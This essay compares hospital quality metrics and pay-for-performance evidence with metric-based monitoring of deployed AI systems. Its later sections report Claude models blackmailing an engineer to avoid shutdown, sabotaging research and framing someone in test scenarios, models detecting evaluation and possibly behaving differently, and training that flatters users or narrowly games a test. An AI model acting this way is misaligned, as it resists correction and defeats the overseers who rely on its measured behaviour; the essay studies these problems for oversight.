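# What clinical quality measurement teaches about overseeing AI behaviour with metrics

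## How hospitals and deployed AI systems are measured

Clinical quality measurement is the practice of scoring hospitals, clinics and doctors on the care they give. Since around 1990, governments and insurers in the United States and Britain have used these scores to inform patients, rank providers and set part of what providers earn. Economists and clinicians have studied the effects on care for almost as long. Companies that run AI systems, along with their customers and regulators, now face a related problem. A chatbot or automated agent may handle far more requests than anyone could read, so the people responsible for it judge its behaviour largely from numbers. Some of the hospital research will not carry over to software because it concerns people and organisations, but the measures are built in much the same way in both fields.

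### The parts of an indicator

A quality indicator is a number meant to show how good care is, and most indicators are fractions. The numerator counts events, and the denominator counts the cases in which the event could have occurred. For example, California's Department of Health Care Access and Information (HCAI) tracks deaths after coronary artery bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked heart arteries. HCAI's *CAP April 30 Slides* (2026) give 288 deaths among 12,949 operations in 2024, a death rate of 2.22%.

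Someone had to decide which deaths and which operations to count in that rate. Surgeons in California performed 15,760 bypass operations in 2024, and the 2.22% covers only the "isolated" ones, done without valve surgery or another major heart procedure at the same time. Patients who have valve surgery with their bypass die more often. In 2023 and 2024, 174 of 3,573 such patients died, or 4.87%. Including them would raise the state's rate even if the surgery itself didn't change.

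Differing definitions also limit which rates an outsider can compare. The *Cardiac Procedures Report* (2025) from the Pennsylvania Health Care Cost Containment Council (PHC4) puts in-hospital mortality after bypass surgery at 1.3% for 2022 and 2023. That isn't directly comparable with California's much higher rate, because California reports "operative mortality", which ordinarily also includes deaths at home within thirty days of surgery. PHC4 also excluded 3,386 of 16,869 hospital stays, about a fifth, before calculating its rates.

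Such removals are often legitimate. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and some disabled people. Its *Define the Denominator Exclusions* tells indicator designers to exclude cases to which the event counted in the numerator cannot apply. For example, a woman who has had both breasts removed does not belong in the denominator of a mammogram screening rate. CMS wants evidence for each exclusion and does not let designers exclude cases because data are systematically missing. Without that last rule, a provider could improve its score by keeping worse records.

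Even a carefully defined rate doesn't account for differences between hospitals' patients. HCAI sorted the 2024 patients into ten nearly equal groups by their predicted risk of death. In the lowest-risk group, 2 of 1,296 patients died, compared with 142 of 1,289 in the highest-risk group, which had almost half of all deaths among the state's 2024 patients. A hospital that treated mainly high-risk patients would look much worse than average on its raw rate. Risk adjustment corrects for this, usually by comparing observed with expected events. HCAI's model predicts each patient's chance of dying from 25 factors, including age, heart failure and earlier heart surgery, and adds those chances to get the expected number of deaths. Suppose a hospital had 9 deaths in 200 operations, a raw rate of 4.5%, and the model expected 10. The ratio of observed to expected deaths is 0.9. Multiplying it by the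 state rate of 2.22% gives an adjusted rate of about 2.0%, slightly better than the state average.

### Structure, process and outcome

The field's standard classification comes from a 1966 article by Avedis Donabedian, a physician and researcher. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, reprinted as Donabedian (2005), distinguished the setting in which care takes place (structure), what clinicians do (process) and what happens to the patient (outcome). The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) still uses the scheme. Its *Types of Health Care Quality Measures* gives as examples the ratio of providers to patients (structure), the share of people with diabetes who had their blood sugar tested and controlled (process), and surgical death rates (outcome).

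Donabedian regarded outcomes as the final check on quality but listed reasons for caution. Many things besides medical care influence outcomes, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a bad result does not show where the fault lies. People may also disagree about what a good outcome is. For example, doctors of the time thought it good practice to fix a congenitally dislocated hip in one position, but this could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day seated on the floor or in the saddle. Process measures show only whether clinicians did what current knowledge recommends, but Donabedian thought this may be more relevant for judging how well someone practises medicine. Facts about structure are easy to collect, but their connection with good care is often unproven. According to AHRQ, most of the measures in public reports on US health care are process measures.

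The division into structure, process and outcome fits AI systems reasonably well. Structure includes whether an operator keeps logs and has staff on call for incidents. Process includes what the system does, such as refusing a request, inventing a citation or acting outside its permissions. Outcome is what then happens to the user or anyone else, such as whether a person who asked about mixing two drugs came to harm. Operators can usually see the process in their own logs but often have no way to learn the outcome.

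### The clinical schemes

Most of the clinical evidence comes from a few schemes. The heart surgery report cards are a form of public reporting, which means publishing providers' scores, whether or not payment depends on them. New York published risk-adjusted death rates for hospitals from December 1990 and for individual surgeons from 1992, and Pennsylvania published both from November 1992 (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003, *Is More Information Better?*). Pennsylvania still publishes its hospital report card. In the July 2025 edition, PHC4 rates hospitals' mortality as significantly lower than expected, significantly higher, or not significantly different, and gives no rating where too few cases remain after exclusions.

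From 2001, England's Department of Health gave each public health care organisation a single published star rating every year. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the rating as a summary of about 50 kinds of targets. Managers of organisations with poor ratings faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal.

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework is a pay-for-performance scheme that ties part of the income of family doctors' practices to their scores on care for conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. It began in 2004, and Scotland abolished it in 2016 (BMJ Group, *Financial incentives alone are no magic bullet to improve quality, say researchers*). At the start, up to 20% of a practice's pay depended on the targets (Checkland, 2023, *Quality improvement in primary care*). The scheme continues in the rest of the UK, and NHS England's *Quality and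 Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) allots 437 points to clinical indicators and 145 to public health. Participation is voluntary, but NHS England imposed this year's changes after the family doctors' committee of the BMA, the doctors' union, had rejected the contract offer (BMA, *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)*).

In the United States, Medicare penalises hospitals directly. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* (Waters, Burns and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme that since 2012 has taken up to 3% of a hospital's Medicare revenue if too many patients with certain conditions return after discharge. Another, begun in 2014, takes 1% from the quarter of hospitals that score worst on preventable harm to patients in hospital. Penalties from these two programmes and a third, which also pays bonuses, totalled $956 million in 2019.

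Through Medicare Advantage, Medicare also pays private insurers to cover people who choose a private plan. The payment for each member rises with the diagnoses on that member's record, so risk adjustment directly determines how much the insurer is paid.

### What an AI dashboard contains and who reads it

An AI dashboard is a regularly updated set of metrics on a deployed system's behaviour. A firm with a customer-service assistant might track the share of answers that reviewers mark as wrong, the share of requests the assistant refuses, and the number of complaints and incidents per thousand conversations. These are fractions, like the surgical death rate, and depend on the same kind of decisions. To calculate an error rate, the firm must decide what counts as an error and which conversations the reviewers see.

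*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys how organisations monitor AI systems in use. It was published as NIST AI 800-4 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and came mainly from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The team began with 23 papers and held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. (The report gives the total as over 250, but these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the papers, which by then numbered 87. This produced six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties.

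| Category | What it measures | A difficulty participants or papers raised |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to check against arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | The quality and transparency of the system's dealings with people | Users ignore requests for feedback, or only unhappy ones reply |
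| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | A system may behave differently under monitoring |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop participants' remarks than of the literature, while security took up a larger share of the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may therefore be relatively underexplored. Outcomes in Donabedian's sense fall mostly under human factors and large-scale impacts, and existing tools measure them poorly. Anthropic's Clio, for example, summarises how people use the company's Claude models while protecting users' privacy. Its developers caution that it cannot establish what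 users intended, and that chat data do not show a system's full effects on society.

Who reads a dashboard depends on the system. Engineers at the company that developed the model watch some figures; the deployer, a business that builds a product on the model, watches others; compliance staff, outside evaluators and government agencies may see a selection. None of them has complete information. A developer does not know how people use its model in a deployer's product unless the deployer monitors that use and reports it. Deployers and outside evaluators often lack access to the model's internal workings. Participants were still asking who should do the monitoring. A patient in Pennsylvania can look up every hospital in one table with one set of definitions, and nothing in the survey suggests that buyers of AI systems have an equivalent. Even the public databases of AI incidents each apply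 their own criteria.

The main finding is that best practices, validated methodologies and a common terminology are all at an early stage. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." NIST's March 2026 announcement, *New Report*, likewise describes AI monitoring as "a vast and fragmented space". The findings are good evidence of what practitioners found hard in spring 2025, but weaker evidence of how well any particular method works, because the team collected opinions and published accounts and did not test any monitoring systems. The literature search also stopped in June 2025, when the market for monitoring tools was already growing quickly.

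### Goodhart's law

Some participants named Goodhart's law and the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching wherever data are plentiful, as major difficulties. Rao and colleagues mention both in a single sentence without an example, so their paper is evidence that practitioners worry about these problems, but not of how often they occur.

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who studied attempts to control inflation through targets for the money supply. He wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". Bevan and Hood, who quote him, explain that people change their behaviour when they know that others will use the data to control them. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997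 about the auditing of British universities.

In the popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure is ruined as soon as anyone sets a target for it. Goodhart's own claim was weaker. He described a tendency in the relationship between two quantities, such as the money supply and inflation. A medical equivalent would be the relationship between how often a practice tests its diabetic patients and how healthy they stay. Careful practices may test more, so the testing rate is some evidence of the overall quality of care before practices are paid for testing. Once they are paid, a careless practice can order the test too and never act on the result. How much the relationship weakens would depend on how many practices do that, which Goodhart's wording leaves as an empirical question.

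### From the metric to the model's behaviour

Bevan and Hood break control by targets into three steps: specifying the desired result in measurable form, monitoring performance against it, and linking some feedback to the measured performance. New York's report cards fit this description well. The state chose deaths after bypass surgery as its measure, collected clinical data and published the results. Feedback reached hospitals through their reputations and their business. Dranove and colleagues note that many insurers and large employers use published death rates when deciding which hospitals to include in their networks.

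With AI systems, the first two steps are already difficult. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. People cannot review everything a busy system produces, so operators use automated graders, which are programs (often AI models themselves) that score another system's outputs or actions. Feedback differs most from the hospital case. A hospital's score changes care because managers and doctors respond to it, while a metric can affect an AI model's behaviour by three routes. To see how they work, suppose a company tracks the share of conversations that end in a complaint.

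Suppose a company tests two candidate versions of a model and releases the one with fewer complaints. If that version gives confident answers whose errors users don't notice, the company has selected for undetected errors. This can happen even if nobody intended it and neither model had any information about the complaint rate.

Reinforcement learning, a common training method, adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If each complaint lowers the score, training favours whatever prevents complaints, which includes solving the user's problem but may also include flattery. Participants in the workshops were already asking how teams bring the latest customer feedback into fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which is how a figure first used on a dashboard can become a training signal.

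A metric may give a false reading if the model detects that it is being tested, even if nobody acts on the metric. Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected that they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use. If they do, a low complaint rate among test users would be a poor guide to the rate among customers.

Bevan and Hood's explanation of Goodhart's law requires someone who knows about the control and responds to it. Only a model's recognition that it is being tested resembles this. Release decisions and training can make a metric stop tracking what it was meant to measure even if the model knows nothing about the metric. They also remove a protection that hospitals have, since a doctor who thinks an indicator is misleading can ignore it and accept a lower score. Reinforcement learning has no such step and pushes the model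 towards a higher score whether or not the score is still meaningful.

The companies that develop AI models resemble hospitals more closely than the models do. Their managers know which figures customers and regulators look at, and they hold most of the data behind those figures. Findings about how hospitals respond to measurement therefore apply most directly to these companies, and apply to the models only through what the companies train, test and release.

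## Rewards attached to a measure: what they change and what happens when they end

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework provides the best evidence on how payments affect measured scores, because it introduced payments for many kinds of care at once and later ended many of them. At the start, it had more than 150 indicators and supplied 20–25% of a practice's income. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, put the more recent share at about 10%.

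### Gains measured against the earlier trend

Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, reviewed 30 studies of what happened to recorded care when the programme's payments began or ended. Eleven had enough data for numerical estimates. Most of these estimates came from interrupted time series, in which researchers fit a line to the scores from before the payments, extend it forward, and take the gap between the line and the actual scores as the effect. Ho and colleagues required at least three measurements on each side of the change.

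Suppose practices tested 64%, 67% and 70% of their diabetic patients in the three years before payments began. If that trend had continued, they would have tested 73% one year later and 79% three years later. If they actually tested 80% in both of those years, the estimated effect of the payments is 7 percentage points at one year and 1 point at three. A simple before-and-after comparison would put the effect at 10 points both times.

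One year after payments began, the median indicator was 6.1 points above its trend, and 74 of 83 indicators were above theirs. After three years, the median was only 0.7 points above trend, and 40 of 72 indicators were above theirs. One year after payments ended, the median indicator was 10.7 points below its expected level, and after three years it was 12.8 points below.

The size of the change depended on the type of care. The table gives the median differences, in percentage points, from trend that Ho and colleagues found. An intermediate outcome is a result such as controlled blood pressure, which matters mainly because it lowers the risk of something worse.

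| Type of indicator | 1 year after payments began | 3 years after they began | 1 year after they ended | 3 years after they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple process (recording blood pressure) | +5.8 | +0.6 | −16.0 | −18.0 |
| Complex process (screening diabetic patients' feet) | +24.3 | +10.1 | −36.6 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcome (controlling blood pressure) | +2.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 | −12.7 |
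| Treatment (flu vaccination) | +3.8 | +3.2 | −3.2 | −2.8 |

Complex processes, which usually need their own appointment, moved most in both directions, whereas a doctor can take a patient's blood pressure during any visit. Indicators that started low also gained most, with a correlation of −0.77 between the score before payment and the gain at one year. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a practice that already checks 95% of its patients can improve by 5 points at most. On some indicators the trend would have passed 100% within three years, so Ho and colleagues left these out of the three-year estimates. Ceilings may therefore make the payments look less effective than they were, although the pattern was similar on indicators well short of 100%.

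Practices gained little over trend from three years of payments and lost far more when the payments ended. This is partly because the two sets of figures cover different indicators. For 14 groups of indicators with data on both the start and the end of payments, the median gain at three years was 1.4 points and the median loss was 3.9, so the gap is much smaller but the loss is still larger.

The two estimates also rest on different assumptions. Care was already improving before 2004, helped by national guidelines and other programmes, and the estimated gain of 0.7 points assumes that it would have kept improving at the same pace without the payments. If progress would have slowed, the payments achieved more than that. Scores were steady before the payments ended, so the estimated losses depend on a weaker assumption. Ho and colleagues also suggest that the payments may have reduced doctors'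 own motivation to maintain quality, which would make care worse once the money stopped. Another possibility is that practices mainly changed what they recorded.

### Recorded care and actual care

The framework's indicators count entries in a practice's computer records. If a doctor doesn't enter a patient's blood pressure, the patient counts as having missed the target. A practice that stops recording will therefore appear to have lost control of its patients' blood pressure, even if the patients are as healthy as before.

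Scotland ended the payments in 2016 to reduce paperwork and free up doctors' time, but it kept collecting data on some of the indicators for three more years. England continued to pay, so Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, used it as a control for 16 indicators, with data from 979 Scottish and 7,921 English practices at the start. This was a better test than most because Scotland ended all the payments together, whereas in other cases officials had usually ended payments for indicators on which practices were already doing well or which they considered less important. Relative to England, Scotland's scores were significantly lower on 12 of the 16 indicators after one year and on 10 after three.

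The falls were largest where the data depended most on a doctor choosing to record it. Doctors record a care plan for someone with serious mental illness by ticking a box. In Scotland the share of these patients with a recorded plan fell from 65% in 2013–14 to 24% in 2018–19, and a 40-point gap with England was attributed to the withdrawal of the reward. Foot screening fell by 23 points relative to England. Blood pressure control fell by 10 to 19 points, depending on the condition. Doctors can type a blood pressure reading into free text, where it's available for the patient's care but doesn't count towards the indicator.

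Prescriptions and laboratory results, by contrast, enter the record more or less automatically. The indicators for blood sugar control, which use laboratory results, fell by 5 points or less after three years. The share of heart disease patients taking drugs to prevent clots fell by 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant. Morales and colleagues conclude that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on actual care. That seems right for prescribing and blood sugar, but it doesn't show that the missing foot checks were done and just not recorded. Foot checks take time, and some practices may have stopped doing them after the payments ended.

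Data from outside the practices give a mixed picture of what the framework achieved. Ho and colleagues studied hospital admissions that good primary care can often prevent. For conditions in the framework, these fell by 2.7% relative to unrelated admissions in the first year and by 7.7% by the third. Other policies also targeted these admissions, so the framework may not explain the whole fall. Deaths from the conditions the framework covered fell no faster than expected from a matched set of other countries.

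### Smaller payments to hospitals

American hospitals have had less money at stake. In 2003 Medicare and Premier Inc., a nationwide hospital group, set up the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration, which paid hospitals bonuses for their care of patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, bypass surgery, and hip or knee replacements. For the first two years, only the top fifth of hospitals earned one. Medicare later added penalties for low scores, and then rewards for reaching a set level or for improving.

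*The Effect Of Pay-For-Performance In Hospitals* (Werner, Kolstad and colleagues, 2011) compared 260 Premier hospitals with 780 others of similar size, location, costs and death rates. Medicare published both groups' scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding payments to public reporting. By 2006, the share of hospitals scoring at least 90% on the combined process measures was 56% in the Premier group and 32% in the comparison group. By 2008, the gap had narrowed to 10 percentage points, and the groups' average scores no longer differed significantly.

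Werner and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the Premier hospitals had little room left to improve. The other hospitals may also have prepared for payments they expected to face soon. Either way, the payments seem to have brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway, at least on these measures. The effect was larger and lasted longer in hospitals that stood to earn more. It was also larger in hospitals with healthy finances, perhaps because better care first required spending on staff and computer systems.

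The bonuses were small. Medicare paid out just over $48 million in five years, or roughly $36,000 a year for each of the 267 hospitals that joined at the start. (Werner and colleagues give an average of about $12,000, but they divide the total among 787 hospitals, about three times as many as joined.)

Premier hospitals did not reduce deaths more than hospitals that only reported their scores publicly. Ashish Jha and colleagues at Harvard compared 252 Premier hospitals with 3,363 of the others, using records of more than six million patients. At the start, 12.33% of patients in Premier hospitals and 12.40% in the others died within 30 days. Six years later the rates were 11.82% and 11.74%, according to HealthDay's *Pay for performance does not improve mortality rates*. Premier had rewarded low mortality directly for heart attacks and bypass surgery, but there was no difference for those patients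 either, according to Harvard Gazette's *Paying hospitals to improve doesn’t work* (2012). Arnold Epstein, the study's senior author, pointed to the small incentives and the programme's lack of focus on outcomes.

A scheme in north-west England partly tests that explanation. All 24 eligible hospital organisations in the region joined an adapted version of Premier in October 2008. In the first year, the top quarter earned a 4% bonus and the next quarter 2%, according to *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*. *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (2012) found that deaths from pneumonia fell by 1.9 percentage points, with smaller, non-significant falls for heart attacks and heart failure. It noted that the English scheme offered larger bonuses than Premier and that its hospitals invested more in improving care. A follow-up, *Long-Term Effect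 of Hospital Pay for Performance on Mortality in England*, found that the reduction seen over the first 18 months had not lasted at 42 months. Larger bonuses may have helped for a time, although the 2012 study can't separate their effect from that of the extra investment.

Medicare nevertheless extended the approach to most American hospitals in 2013, through the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program. The maximum penalty started at 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments and reached 2% in 2017. Nearly every hospital took part, so there was no obvious control group. *Association between degree of exposure to the Hospital Value Based Purchasing Program* (Banerjee, McCormick and colleagues, 2019) compared hospitals that depended heavily on Medicare, where Medicare patients accounted for an average of 61% of patient days, with hospitals that depended on it less, where the average was 41%. If the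 penalties worked, deaths should have fallen more in the first group. Changes in death rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia differed between the groups by 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points, and none of the differences was significant.

This design could miss an effect that was equally strong in both groups. Two earlier studies that used exempt hospitals as controls also found no change in mortality, but those hospitals were either small and rural or already under similar state incentives. Waters and colleagues report that most studies of the programme found no effect on a wide range of measures, though there was modest evidence of improvement in pressure ulcers and pneumonia deaths. They also examined Medicare's three hospital programmes together, including the readmissions penalty, and found no consistent improvement.

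### When to stop paying for a measure

If a reward mostly speeds up improvement for a few years, paying for the same measure indefinitely is poor value. Werner and colleagues suggest paying until performance has improved and then moving the money to something new, particularly where the main cost of improving is a one-off, but they add that someone must keep monitoring the old measure. The later results from Scotland support continued monitoring, since high scores there did not last by themselves. Morales and colleagues recommend collecting data for a period after any withdrawal, preferably data that depend little on how doctors write their notes. For blood pressure, that could include how intensively doctors prescribe drugs for it.

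Ending a payment sometimes does no visible harm because another payment covers the same work. An earlier study followed eight of the framework's indicators for about six years after the payments for them ended and found no decline. But seven of the eight were for processes such as measuring blood pressure, and practices were still paid for controlling blood pressure, which they could not show without measuring it. Morales and colleagues also describe a trial of alcohol screening in which twelve weeks of payments had no lasting benefit, while training and support led to an improvement that was still present after nine months.

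Evidence from Tower Hamlets, in east London, leaves open whether monitoring without payment is enough to maintain scores. There, 29 of 36 practices left the framework for a local scheme, which kept paying for 33 of the framework's 77 indicators, tracked 23 on dashboards without payment and dropped 21. Tzortziou Brown and colleagues examined 16 of the 77 before and after the change. In the practices that left, scores fell significantly on all five indicators that still earned money, five of the six on dashboards and four of the five that the scheme had dropped. Neither dashboards nor continued payment prevented a decline, and the researchers suspect that the switch itself disrupted the practices' record-keeping and monitoring. The practices had also chosen whether to leave, and the gap between those that left and those that stayed shrank once patients whom practices had excluded were counted.

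Other measures deserve to go because they were unsuitable from the beginning. Mark Chassin, then president of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and colleagues set out four criteria in *Accountability Measures* (2010) for measures used to hold hospitals to account:

- Strong evidence shows that the process leads to better outcomes.
- The measure accurately captures whether clinicians carried out the process.
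- Few other steps have to happen between the process and the better outcome.
- The measure has little or no chance of causing harm as a side effect.

The framework's mental health indicator does badly on the second criterion, because a tick shows that a plan exists but not how good it is. Foot screening is weaker on the third, since it helps only if someone treats the problems it finds.

The best-known failure on the fourth criterion is a rule about how soon pneumonia patients should receive antibiotics. Premier rewarded the timing of antibiotics (Irshad, Janko and Koshy, 2013, *In the Literature*), and Medicare and the Joint Commission scored hospitals on it too. At first they counted how many pneumonia patients received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The rule had some support from observational studies in which patients treated early were less likely to die. But doctors in a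 busy emergency department often can't confirm pneumonia within four hours, and some gave antibiotics to people who turned out not to have it. The measure didn't count these patients because it covered only those with a final diagnosis of pneumonia. Medicare and the Joint Commission first extended the limit to six hours and later dropped the measure.

### Watching a metric and training on it

The same distinction between monitoring and rewarding applies to AI. A company can monitor a metric and have staff investigate when it gets worse, or it can train a model on the metric or on examples of the behaviour the metric is meant to detect.

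In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied what such training does to a test. Anthropic, where most of the team work, had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios. For example, a model might learn that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair, and use this for blackmail. The team averaged the results of three such tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, and found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

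The team generated many scenarios similar to the test and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which the AI did not take the unethical option. This only reduced the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics and values then brought it down to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens (words or fragments of words) brought it to about 1%.

Training on test-like cases nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in a separate automated audit, which covered a much wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

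A different set of training data carried over better. In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI neither faces a dilemma itself nor takes any actions. Three million tokens of this material improved the test score as much as the 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model did best overall on misaligned behaviour in the audit. The broader range of situations was not enough on its own, because the content of the advice also mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate on the test was 19%.

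Released models also provide some evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments because the two models also differed in other ways. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. Haiku 4.5 was the only other released model trained on such scenarios, so its perfect score is weak evidence about its wider behaviour. The later models' scores are more informative, but Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't rule out cases in which a model would choose to take catastrophic action.

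In these results, as in the clinical ones, the score that people were trying to improve rose by more than independent evidence of the underlying quality did. Ho and colleagues recommend evaluating payment schemes with independent measurements where possible, instead of the data that practices report to be paid. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a set of tests that it keeps out of training and that differ substantially from the training cases. Kutasov and colleagues would have seen an apparent success if they had used a test that resembled the training cases too closely.

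The cause of the gap is different, though. Some of the framework's gains probably came from better record-keeping, whereas the model really did stop blackmailing people in the test scenarios, but its improvement was narrow. Narrowness would matter less in medicine, because a foot check is useful to the patient even if nothing else about the practice improves. Nobody benefits when a model declines to blackmail a fictional engineer, so the test is valuable only as a sign of how the model would behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues accept direct training for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one trick for getting round a model's safeguards, where the tested behaviour is itself what the developer wants to fix.

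What a model learns from a set of examples also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different statements of how a model should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could end up with different values. A developer therefore can't assume that examples that worked well on one model will have the same effect on the next.

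The clinical findings on withdrawing rewards apply least well to AI. A medical practice can stop doing foot checks when the payments for them end, but a model doesn't revert when a company stops training it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution, and on high-quality example conversations, lasted through later reinforcement learning. That later training was meant to make the model harmless, so the result doesn't show whether the benefits would survive training that rewarded something else.

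A closer parallel to Scotland would arise if a company trained a new model without examples it had used for the previous one, perhaps because the old model had a perfect score. The new model might never learn the behaviour. Continuing to run the old test would be an easy way to find out, and the result would be more informative than before because the company would no longer be training on similar cases.

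## What the measures leave out

A payment or target can improve the care it covers and still do harm overall if doctors make time for that care by neglecting other work. This harm is hard to detect because the neglected work is often unmeasured. Researchers have looked for such harm in British health care, and OpenAI has described a similar failure in one of its models.

### Measured and unmeasured work

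Bevan and Hood divide an organisation's performance into four parts:

- Priority work with good indicators. In England's star ratings, waiting times came closest to this, although even those data contained errors.
- Priority work with poor indicators, which raise false alarms or miss real failures. Raw death rates and readmission rates belong here.
- Priority work with no usable data. In the star ratings, this included much of the evidence on whether treatment was effective.
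- Work that the government considers less important and sets no targets for.

A manager can read the answer off a good indicator as if it were a dial. Most indicators are closer to what an earlier book, quoted by Bevan and Hood, called "tin openers", which "do not give answers but prompt investigation and inquiry". AI metrics can also prompt investigation. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on OpenAI's test of how often its models avoid producing hateful content, while an earlier model had scored 0.943. Staff investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. Anyone who relied on the score alone would have concluded that the new model was worse.

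Anyone who relies on targets assumes that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole. A hospital could earn three stars, the top rating, while one of its clinical services was dangerously bad. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Bevan and Hood note that deaths like these would not have lowered a star rating.

When an organisation reports that it has met a target, there are four possibilities, and the government can't tell which is true from the scores alone. Suppose four eye clinics all report seeing every new patient on time. The first does so and treats all its patients well. The second does so by cancelling existing patients' appointments. The third sees new patients on time, but only for a brief chat that leads to no treatment. The fourth misses the target and alters the dates.

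### When rewarding one task harms another

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure well. Bevan and Hood cite it for the conclusion that neither a few good indicators nor a larger number of poor ones will prevent significant distortion. A simple version with two tasks shows when rewarding one leads the worker to neglect the other.

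Suppose a doctor on a flat salary prefers to spend four hours a day with new patients and four on follow-up appointments. Let *x* be the extra hours with new patients and *y* the extra hours on follow-up, where a negative number means fewer hours. The burden of changing the day, in effort and inconvenience, is ½*x*² + ½*y*² + *kxy*. Extra time on one task makes time on the other more burdensome if *k* is positive and less burdensome if *k* is negative.

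The employer can't measure follow-up, so it offers a bonus worth 1.5 for each extra hour with new patients. The doctor then chooses *x* and *y* to maximize 1.5*x* minus the cost, which gives *x* = 1.5/(1 − *k*²) and *y* = −*kx*.

| How the tasks interact | *k* | Hours with new patients | Hours on follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for the doctor's energy | 0.5 | 6 | 3 |
| They don't affect each other | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
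| Work on one makes the other easier | −0.5 | 6 | 5 |

The bonus reduces follow-up only in the first row. Even there it may be worthwhile, since patients gain two hours of new-patient care and lose one hour of follow-up. It does harm overall if an hour of follow-up is worth more than twice as much to patients as an hour of new-patient care. In that case the employer should keep the flat salary, even though it can measure work with new patients well.

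### How much neglect researchers have found

The UK's Quality and Outcomes Framework allows a direct test because researchers also had data on care it never rewarded. Ho and colleagues report results for 19 indicators of this care. One year after payments began for other care, the median change from the earlier trend was 0.0 percentage points. After three years, the median indicator was 1.9 points below trend, and the middle half ranged from 5.5 points below to 0.1 above. The median rewarded indicator was then 0.7 points above trend, so the typical loss was small but at least as large as the typical gain.

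Almost all of the decline was in simple processes. The median for nine of these was 4.3 points below trend after three years, compared with 0.2 points for ten treatment indicators. Doctors may have skipped quick checks but still prescribed the right drugs, or they may have done the checks without recording them, as may have happened in Scotland when the payments ended. All 19 indicators come from a single study, and the estimates rely on the same assumption about trends as those for rewarded care.

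Some care outside the scheme improved. Ho and colleagues describe "halo effects", in which paying for an activity in one group of patients was associated with more of it in groups the payments didn't cover. Studies found this for recording risk factors and for advice on giving up smoking. This corresponds to the last row of the table, since a practice that has set up reminders for one group of patients can easily use them for another.

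The best-known case of serious harm is from Bristol Eye Hospital, where a waiting-time target covered first appointments but not follow-ups. Managers cancelled follow-ups to meet the target, according to Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003). Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost vision over two years as a result, based on the hospital's clinical incident forms, and that this is probably an underestimate.

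The case became public through *On target?*, a 2003 report by Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee. The committee's chair, Tony Wright, later complained that newspapers had inflated the number of victims from tens to hundreds and then thousands. In the debate (Hansard, 2004), he also said that almost nobody who gave evidence wanted to abolish targets, and that people running services had repeatedly said targets gave their work a focus.

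The Bristol case is good evidence that a target can cause severe neglect, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Follow-up appointments are also delayed for reasons other than targets. HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in English health care, describes a patient with advanced loss of vision whose follow-ups were repeatedly delayed over 13 months because the eye service lacked capacity.

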